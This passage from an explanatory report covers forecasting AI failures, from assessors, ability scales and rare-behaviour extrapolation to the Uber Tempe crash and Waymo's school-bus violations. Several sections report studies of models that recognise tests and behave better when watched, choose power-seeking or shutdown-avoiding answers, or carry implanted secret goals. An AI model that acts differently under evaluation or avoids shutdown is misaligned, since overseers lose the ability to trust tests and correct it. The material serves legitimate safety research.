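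Earlier experiments give that reply some support. Researchers trained a model to have a secret or a hidden goal, then asked an investigator to discover it, and the same kinds of tools clearly helped. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the cause lies. If a model has learned to keep a certain word secret, the word shows up in its activations although it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can look for anything in the activations that seems unrelated to the conversation. The cause of Gemma's mistake was in the prompt, along with everything else that might have caused it. In a safety case, a search of the activations might therefore provide some evidence that a model has no implanted secret, but very little about how the model will respond to an unfamiliar prompt.

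Supporters of these tools also argue that they are meant to suggest explanations, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined the four published cases in which the NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, such as replying in Russian to an English prompt because of faulty training data. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. Both models named the cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This is a small sample, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, but the result suggests that choosing between explanations is harder than suggesting them.

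### Training a model to predict itself

The same experiments can also be used to train models. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and the much larger Qwen3.5 397B on about 40,000. After giving an answer, the model had to reply yes or no when asked whether a given edit would have changed what it did.

Both models became much better at this. On conversations they had not trained on, including quite different simulated safety tests, their AUROC came within 0.03 of what Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the same conversations. The improvement also carried over to a task that the training had not covered, in which a user describes a quarrel, says who they think was in the wrong, and asks the model for its verdict. The model must then say whether its verdict would have been different without the user's opinion. Before training, Qwen3 8B always answered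 yes. Afterwards it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made the difference and in 9% of the cases where it hadn't, compared with 67% and 12% for Opus. The larger model got better at ranking the cases but still answered yes far too rarely, doing so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had made the difference.

This improvement did not depend on self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the claims about Qwen3 8B, and it predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself. Qwen also predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself. Belinda Li and others had found that self-prediction worked better with the same two models on a narrower task, and Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. A separate model trained on enough experiments may therefore forecast a model's behavior as well as the model itself can.

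Training the models to *explain* their behaviour worked less well. They learned to write reports that named the causes of their behaviour and the experiments supporting those claims. The larger model became better at recognising when a planted hint had determined its answer (from 59% to 68% correct), but the smaller one did not improve. When other models used the explanations to predict the effects of edits, the weaker observers became more accurate and the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to make confident, specific statements about what would have changed their behaviour, and many of these were wrong. They sometimes led a strong observer to a wrong prediction when it would have predicted correctly from the conversation alone. Before training, the explanations had not affected any observer's accuracy, unlike the explanations of medical and other records that Mayne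 and colleagues tested.

Part of the reason may be that the yes-or-no answers the models learned from came from measured results, while the explanations were Opus's or Qwen's interpretation of those results. Karvonen and colleagues also note that their two tests may underrate what the models learned. The hint questions were short and had one obvious cause, unlike the long conversations used in training. Strong observers also already predicted so well that only a very good explanation could have helped them.

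### A competition on olympiad problems

A competition now under way, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), should give a broader test. It asks researchers to work out which correct answers a model reached by a reliable method. The

 problems and many of the models come from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), an annual contest in which AI systems solve new and difficult mathematical problems; the models are among its best entries. Mathematicians rewrite each problem as a template, such as a geometry problem in which the side lengths of a triangle can vary, with a short program that computes the correct answer. The organisers can then generate as many variants as they like. Given a problem that a model has solved, entrants must predict whether the model will fail on most variants of a certain type.

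The organisers plan to use 180 problems and at least eight models, and will keep 30 problems secret for the final test. They have tried two simple methods on one small model, using a set of cases of which half were robust. A probe on the last token of the problem was right at best 58% of the time, with a margin of 7.5 points, hardly better than guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence at each stage of its reasoning reached 69%, with a margin of 10 points.

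The rules allow entries to use a model's activations, its weights and any statistics about its output. A winning entry would therefore be evidence that reading activations helps only if it beat the best method that didn't use them. Štefánik and colleagues plan to publish the final ranking on 1 December 2026, and no earlier results had turned up by the first week of October.

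## Forecasting failure without explaining it

Entrants in the AIMO competition must predict whether a model will fail, but they don't have to find out why. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and others propose a general version of this approach, which is to forecast whether an AI system's output will be valid without predicting the output itself. Valid can mean correct, safe or whatever else the user needs.

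They see forecasting as having an advantage over explainable AI because people can check the result more easily. Anyone can observe whether a trip ended safely, but not whether a language model's explanation is faithful. The forecaster also doesn't need to model how the system works, or even use the same inputs.

### A second model that predicts the first

An assessor is a second model that estimates the chance that an AI system will succeed on a particular input. To build one, a developer runs the system on many questions with known answers, records which it gets right, and trains a classifier to predict from a question whether the system will answer it correctly. The assessor can then score a new question before the system has seen it. The user picks a threshold and sends every question that scores below it to a person or a better system. In a 2022 experiment by Zhou and others, a small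 language model learned to predict a larger one's failures well enough to screen out nearly half of them.

Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, score a model and its assessor as a pair. Ranking assessors alone would reward a useless model, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. Ranking models by accuracy alone can also mislead. Suppose a hospital puts 100 questions to two models and can tolerate wrong answers to at most 5% of the questions it lets through:

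| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 80 | 60 |
| What its assessor does | Gives every question a score of 0.8 | Gives 56 questions a high score, of which B gets 55 right |
| Questions the hospital can use it for | 0 | 56 |

Model A's assessor detects no pattern in A's mistakes, so the hospital must accept either all of its answers, a fifth of which are wrong, or none. With model B it can accept 56 answers and expect about 2% of them to be wrong. B is the safer choice, although it is right less often. For film recommendations A would be better, since 80 good suggestions are worth more than 55 and a bad one does little harm. Putting predictability ahead of performance is only sensible where a mistake does much more harm than a refusal, though *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues for it in general.

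Pacchiardi and colleagues plot the model's accuracy on the accepted questions against the share of questions rejected. The curve shows the largest share of questions a user can accept while keeping errors within a given tolerance, which they call the predictably valid region. In the example, at a tolerance of 5%, this region is 0% of questions for A and 56% for B.

The study tested twelve simple assessors on each of 41 language models, using only the text of the questions. The assessors were trained on MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. On new questions from the same set, most did about as well as guessing, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. The best model-assessor pairs still had a fairly large valid region at a tolerance of 20%, but this required little predictive skill, since the best model was already right 75% of the time. The region shrank drastically at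 10% and almost vanished below 5%. On a different benchmark the results were worse and different pairs performed best, so a user could not have relied on the MMLU-Pro results to choose the best pair.

These were baselines for others to beat, and the rules allow assessors that read a model's activations. Human predictions aren't an easy alternative. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an online challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance.

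### Matching abilities to demands

An assessor that reads only the wording of a question may learn that a model often fails questions mentioning integrals, but this doesn't help it predict results on questions about law. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead describe every question in the same general terms. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions, from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, on 18 scales from 0 to 5. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, five cover kinds of knowledge, and two measure how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

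Each step up a scale is meant to represent a roughly tenfold drop in the share of people who could solve the item. Five of the researchers rated a sample themselves and resolved their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's ratings scored 0.86 for agreement with theirs, on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items whose demands on the other scales are no higher. For example, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Unlike accuracy, ability doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama's accuracy on the relevant items was 62%. Repeating the hardest ones 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

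Zhou and colleagues illustrate the matching with a model that has four abilities, at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Suppose the item is a university chemistry question with one easy sum. A simple formula turns the gap between ability $a$ and demand $d$ into a chance of success, $\sigma(a-d) = 1/(1+e^{-(a-d)})$:

| | Model's ability | Item's demand | Gap | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
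| Understanding other minds | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.73 |
| Knowledge of natural science | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 4 | 1 | +3 | 0.95 |
| Spatial reasoning | 2 | 0 | +2 | 0.88 |

The forecast is failure, and the explanation is that the model doesn't know enough chemistry. The table also implies that more knowledge or an easier chemistry question would change the result, but better spatial reasoning would not.

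Combining the chances in the table into a single probability of success is harder. One formula that Zhou and colleagues tried takes their geometric mean, which here is $(0.73 \times 0.12 \times 0.95 \times 0.88)^{1/4} \approx 0.52$. (The full version includes all 18 demands and the chance of guessing.) This gives the model about even odds on a question far beyond its knowledge, because the high chances for three abilities that the question hardly tests offset the low chance for knowledge. The formula is still somewhat useful for ranking questions, but its probabilities differed from actual success rates by about 21 percentage points on average.

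Their best forecasts came from an assessor trained on the ratings. They compared it with assessors that used the text of each item, testing both on 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The table gives the average AUROC, with more weight on the more accurate models.

| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
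| The item's text, read by a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The item's text, as averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model did as well as the ratings. The ratings had an advantage on new benchmarks, where the word vectors did slightly worse than guessing. From familiar tasks to new benchmarks, the AUROC fell more for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the larger drop partly to a shortage of very hard items, which left few failures to learn from.

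*Nature* published the work in 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the published version, states that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This accuracy is a different measure from the AUROC figures above. In the 2025 preprint, GPT-4o's AUROC is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. GPT-4o got 71% of the items right, so always predicting success would be 71% accurate on those items.

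### Does the method explain as well as predict?

Zhou and colleagues claim that it does, and describe the explanations as causal. Their own additional tests give the claim only partial support.

The trained assessor doesn't use a model's ability profile. It uses the ratings and results to learn which items the model tends to fail, so its good forecasts don't depend on the explanation a user would read. The formulas that do use the profile reached an average AUROC of at most 0.76.

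An assessor given only how unusual, long and guessable each item was scored 0.74 on familiar tasks, so much of what makes success predictable has little to do with any particular ability. An assessor given the ability and knowledge ratings instead scored 0.83 on those tasks. On new benchmarks, the assessor using the ratings scored 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the one using the three features. The ratings therefore contain information that the cruder features lack, and it carries over better to unfamiliar material.

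A harder problem is that demands tend to rise together. Items that need abstraction usually also need logic and careful monitoring of one's own thinking, with some correlations above 0.8, so a model's failure on such an item could be due to any of them. To show that a lack of chemistry knowledge caused the failure, someone would have to rewrite the question so that it needed less chemistry but was otherwise the same, then see whether the model succeeded. Karvonen and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on prompts, but the forecasting tests of the general scales did not include any. The profiles describe in readable terms what correlates with success and failure, and some of those correlates are probably also causes.

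### Agents on long tasks

Most of this evidence comes from single questions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their items require interaction or adapting to events. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 report that people could not reliably anticipate a software-engineering agent's failures.

The simplest forecast for a long task uses one demand, its length. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. If $h$ is the length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance on a task of length $t$ is

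$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to 19 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of less than a minute. Ord found that this curve fitted agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks fairly well, but left open whether it holds elsewhere. The curve could help a manager decide how much to delegate at once, but it gives every task of the same length the same forecast, so it can't identify which ones will fail.

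### Failures that nobody has seen yet

An assessor needs failures to learn from, and for the worst kinds of failure there may be none. A clean record still limits how high the failure rate can be. If each of $n$ independent trials has a chance $p$ of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

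After 1,000 trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. An agent with that record could still fail 3,000 times in a million cases.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

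The bound is so weak because it treats every trial without a failure alike, however close the system came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from each trial by measuring near misses. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so even if it nearly always refuses a request for dangerous instructions, it may still have, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of providing them. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They can often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a particular harmful answer, without waiting for the model to produce that answer.

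The more requests people send, the higher the elicitation probability of the worst one is likely to be. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Using the statistics of extreme values, Jones and colleagues expect that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test, then extend the curve. Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000. In base 10, $-\log Q$ has fallen from 4 to 3. Under the formula, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The worst of 10,000 requests should therefore elicit the behavior about 0.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 2% of the time.

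Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, with requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play. They forecast how often these prompts would lead Claude to pick a misaligned answer, such as one that gained it power or avoided a shutdown. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test cases, not just the most extreme ones. The table converts their average errors into factors, so 10 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

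| What they forecast | Extrapolation from the worst cases | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst request | 50 | 250 |
| Share of requests likely to draw out a key word of the harmful answer | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20 | 320 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

For the worst request, the extrapolation came within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, so a minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average error. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

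These errors make the method unreliable for estimating how many incidents to expect. It is more useful for warning that a behaviour absent from a test may appear later. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing the key word, its forecasts of whether the worst request would succeed more often than not were right 75% of the time. But the forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test, whereas companies handle billions of requests a day. The test for misaligned choices also used multiple-choice questions, and Jones and colleagues warn that a model may act differently in open-ended situations.

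### When the test doesn't resemble the use

All of these forecasts assume that future cases resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they point out that attackers adapt their requests to the model. The $3/n$ bound depends on the same assumption. If 2% of the cases in real use are of a kind that never came up in 1,000 trials without a failure, the agent might fail on all of them, and its overall failure rate could be about 2.3% instead of 0.3%. A new version of the agent raises a similar problem, because the old trials tested a different system.

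Trials may also depend on one another. A developer who runs 50 prompts 20 times each has 1,000 results, but if the agent does the same thing every time it sees a given prompt, there are only 50 independent trials and the bound is 6%. After release, thousands of copies of one model share weaknesses, so even if a forecast of the average failure rate is right, the failures could all happen on the same day, when the copies encounter the same unusual web page.

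An agent that behaves differently when tested is harder to deal with, because more testing doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of real cases, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those. Its failure rate under test is then 0.05%, and it has about a 61% chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure. A tester who saw no failures would conclude that the rate is at most 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate. Extrapolating from near misses doesn't help either, since an agent that recognises a test may also have fewer of those. An assessor trained on the test results would underestimate the failure rate too.

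Language models can already distinguish tests from real use to some extent. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that recognising a test affects behaviour. Models took fewer covert actions against their instructions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not.

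Developers can reduce the problem by taking their test cases from real use, which are harder for an agent to recognise as tests. Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so that developers can see the maximum rising before the behaviour occurs. In a safety case, a clean test record can support a claim about the failure rate only alongside evidence that the trials were independent, that they resembled the intended use, and that the agent would have acted the same way if it had believed it was not being tested.

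## Driverless cars on public roads

A company can make its tests resemble real use by running them on the streets where its cars will later carry passengers. Uber was doing this in Tempe, Arizona, when one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo, was steering and braking by itself using a driving system Uber had added, while an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

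The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had recorded what its sensors detected and how the software responded, so the investigators could follow the last six seconds before impact almost step by step.

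### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber's software gave each object it detected a type, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that type and the object's earlier positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. Whenever the type changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave objects of type "other" no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were.

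| Seconds before impact | Type given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
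| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Her positions over the whole period would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road. But the software changed the type it assigned her so often that it never had much more than a second of positions to work with. When it had some, it predicted that she would move along the road, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and only very hard braking could have prevented a collision. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber worried that false alarms would otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning when the delay began.

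After that second, Uber had designed the car to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to soften an impact. So 0.2 seconds before hitting Herzberg, the car sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown. The operator, who had spent five of the last six seconds looking down towards where she kept her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph.

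This explanation meets Hempel and Oppenheim's standard almost completely, because the software's rules and the sequence of types together imply that the car would not brake hard. The explanation also supports counterfactuals. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away and needed about 140 feet to stop within Uber's limits on braking. It could therefore have stopped in time if the software had kept her earlier positions and predicted from them that she would cross. Even at 1.2 seconds, braking as hard as the road surface allowed would have made the impact much slower.

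Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and brakes hard even when it can't avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate for a case its engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would respond to other pedestrians.

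### Who could have predicted the crash

Someone who relied on Uber's record would not have expected the crash. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and the crash, they had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit Uber's. None of Uber's cars had hit a pedestrian. Based on this record, the main danger seemed to be other drivers hitting the car from behind.

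The record was also much too short. By the $3/n$ bound, 50,000 trips without a death show only that the rate is probably below 6 deaths per 100,000 trips. The route was 11.2 miles long, so this limit is about 500 times the average US road death rate per mile. Every trip also had an operator who could take over, so the record described the car and operator together.

An engineer who had read the design was much better able to predict this kind of crash. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks. The engineer could also have read the rules for discarding earlier positions and delaying the brakes, and predicted that the car would react late to a person crossing there if the software kept changing its classification of that person. The engineer could not have learned from the rules whether this would happen with a woman with a bicycle in the dark.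 Uber could have found out by wheeling a bicycle across a closed road at night in front of one of its cars. Forecasting this kind of crash therefore required understanding the mechanism, thinking of the case and testing it. Uber could have prevented the crash without knowing the date or the victim, which nobody could have forecast.

The operator's inattention was easier to predict. People tend to stop watching a machine that rarely needs them, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. A camera in the car showed that the operator had spent 34% of the driving time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same road, about 23 minutes before the crash. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one less than five months earlier, as Fortune reports, and its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests. In Volvo's simulations,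 that system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The software's rules explain why the car failed to brake, but a full explanation of Herzberg's death also has to include why Uber relied on one person to notice.

### Waymo and the school buses

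Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, and wait until the signals are off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past while the signals were still on.

In October, Waymo's engineers found a cause, which the company described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car that had stopped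 for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on to get out of its way.

The feature for priority vehicles was older than the release, and Waymo states that it had not caused this behaviour before. The fault came from combining the feature with the new predictions. An engineer who checked either part alone could easily have missed the fault, so it was harder to forecast than the one in Tempe.

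Waymo sent corrected software to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, and formally recalled the old version in December. It linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. But the fault probably did not cause every violation. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the city's school district filmed 19 between 19 August and 14 November, so at least seven are missing from Waymo's 12. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, three months before Waymo released the software it blamed.

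### After the fix

The Austin school district complained of five violations after Waymo's 5 November letter to it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some cars did not have the fix until 17 November, so these violations are weak evidence against it. A violation on 1 December is stronger evidence. By late January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four since the update. Waymo also brought two cars to a four-hour test with seven buses from different manufacturers. The official whose staff helped with the test told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed.

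The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the best-documented case, which happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

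That account does not involve a car trying to get out of a bus's way. Waymo may have been right about the cause it found in October, and its new software may have removed that cause, but the car still passed the bus for a different reason. To conclude that a failure will not recur, one must know that the cause was the only one, that the change removed it, and that later changes will not introduce another. The first two are hard to establish, and Waymo's account of the August release shows why the third cannot be assumed.

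On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents happened after November 2025. The fix therefore did not end the problem, though it may still have reduced how often incidents happen, because the period after it is several times longer than the period before. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

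Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it. We also can't estimate an upper limit on the failure rate from those months without knowing how many school buses the cars encountered.

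### How a safety case is built

No single test or diagnosis can support a claim that a driverless car is safe, so developers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. In 2020, Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, published UL 4600, a standard for such cases. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard requires a written argument that the car is safe, lists many hazards and mistakes that the argument must address, and calls for independent assessment. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or tell developers how to build the car.

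The part of a safety case that covers school buses might go as follows:

1. **Operating conditions.** The developer states where and when the car may drive, for example on city streets at up to 45 mph, including during school hours, but not in heavy rain.
2. **Hazards.** The developer lists what could go wrong there, including that the car passes a stopped bus while a child is crossing.
3. **Claims.** The main claim is that the car waits until the bus switches off its signals. This depends on smaller claims that the car detects the signals, that no other rule overrides the one to wait, and that remote assistants answer correctly.
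4. **Evidence.** The developer supports each smaller claim separately, with tests, simulations, analysis of the software or records from the road.
5. **Monitoring.** Once the car is in service, the developer counts how often it passes a stopped bus. If the rate exceeds a limit set in advance, the claim has failed and the developer must correct the argument as well as the car.

Explanations of individual decisions are most useful for checking the claim that no other rule overrides the one to wait. In its account of the fault, Waymo identifies the rule that did, and an engineer can check whether the new software still allows this. For a sufficiently simple part of the software, a proof like the one for the satellites could cover every combination of inputs. But explaining how the car detected one bus's lights does not show how often it will miss other buses' lights. The developer has to count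 misses over many encounters, with different buses and in different lighting, and count the remote assistants' mistakes in the same way. Nobody can explain in advance a hazard that nobody listed, and only the overall record gives any idea of how much risk such hazards add.

Aurora, a company that took over Uber's self-driving unit in January 2021, published the framework of its safety case later that year. It rests on five claims about the vehicles and the company:

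- The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal driving.
- It is acceptably safe when something breaks.
- The company finds and corrects safety problems.
- The vehicle copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- The company itself can be trusted.

Aurora divides each of these into more detailed claims. The framework lets outsiders look for gaps in the argument, but they would also need the evidence to judge whether the claims are true.

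The Tempe crash is a good reason to include the last of Aurora's claims, even though it may look like public relations. Uber's software was still in development and everyone expected it to fail sometimes, so safety depended on how well the company supervised its operators. The wrong answer from Michigan also shows that a case limited to the car's software would leave out people who help to control it.

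A developer who can't yet support a claim can narrow the conditions its cars operate in. In 2026, Waymo recalled software that could let its cars drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA records that the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy. NHTSA also records that Waymo restricted freeway driving in response to another fault, which could take cars into closed construction zones on freeways. Restrictions like these can work even if the engineers are wrong about the cause.

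Austin's school district asked Waymo to take the same approach and stop driving at the times when children use school buses. Waymo refused, arguing that its cars were already safer around school buses than human drivers, who commit thousands of school-bus violations in Austin every year. That may be true, but a lower rate of violations doesn't show that Waymo had found every cause of its cars' violations.

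### Comparing crash rates

The broadest statistical evidence comes from comparing driverless cars' crashes with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) covers Waymo's driving without a person at the wheel through January 2025. Its Waymo crash data come from the reports the company must file with NHTSA. Its data on human drivers come from police reports and mileage estimates, matched to the places and kinds of road where Waymo operates.

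Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions. Those causing an injury were 96% less frequent (95% interval 87% to 99%), and those setting off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common with Waymo's cars.

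Waymo's own researchers carried out the study, although outsiders can check the crash reports. Human drivers don't report every minor injury to the police, so researchers must estimate how many crashes are missing. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and a careful driver in a new car would crash less often. Correcting for these problems might shrink the difference, but they are unlikely to explain all of a reduction as large as the one at junctions.

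The study provides very little evidence about deaths, because at the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, one would expect only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. Koopman also argues that a low average is not enough for safety if a car drives negligently in particular situations or shifts risk onto vulnerable people. For example, none of the school bus violations led to a collision, so they would not have counted as crashes however often they happened. The study's data also end almost seven months before the August release, so they describe earlier software.

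An insurer or a city still needs an average to decide whether more driverless cars would mean fewer injuries. Parents whose children cross in front of a school bus need a forecast of how the cars will behave there, and Kusano and colleagues did not measure that behavior.

Sometimes a company compares its car with a human driver in a single crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. Blad reports that, according to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and its model showed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Even if the model is right, it assumes that the human driver would have been going as fast as the car when the child appeared, and a careful driver might have slowed down before then.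 NHTSA is also investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at the start and end of the day.

### Telling pedestrians what the car will do

Pedestrians usually judge whether a car will stop from its movement, and sometimes from the driver's face. Since a driverless car may have nobody to look at, researchers have tried fitting lights that signal when the car is giving way. Such a light is a very short explanation, because it shows pedestrians that the car is slowing to let them cross.

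Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2022) tested a light that signals when a car is giving way in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*. Sixty people each made 50 crossings in a room with a projected street, where cars approached and either gave way or drove on. On some crossings, the light came on when the car gave way. For some participants it came on one second before the car began to brake, and for others one second after.

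People trusted the car more when it used the light, and those who saw the light before the car braked started to cross earlier. The light therefore helped them anticipate what the car would do next. But in two of the experiment's crossings, the light came on and the car did not stop. The first time this happened, 35% of the participants walked into the road.

They had made the same mistake as the drivers who relied on the lamp on the delivery robot's mast. A car that slows early and visibly, a form of legible motion, gives a pedestrian less notice than a light that comes on before the brakes, but she can see that the car is actually slowing. People may also take more risks in a simulator than in front of a real car, so the 35% is probably too high for a real street.

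## AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

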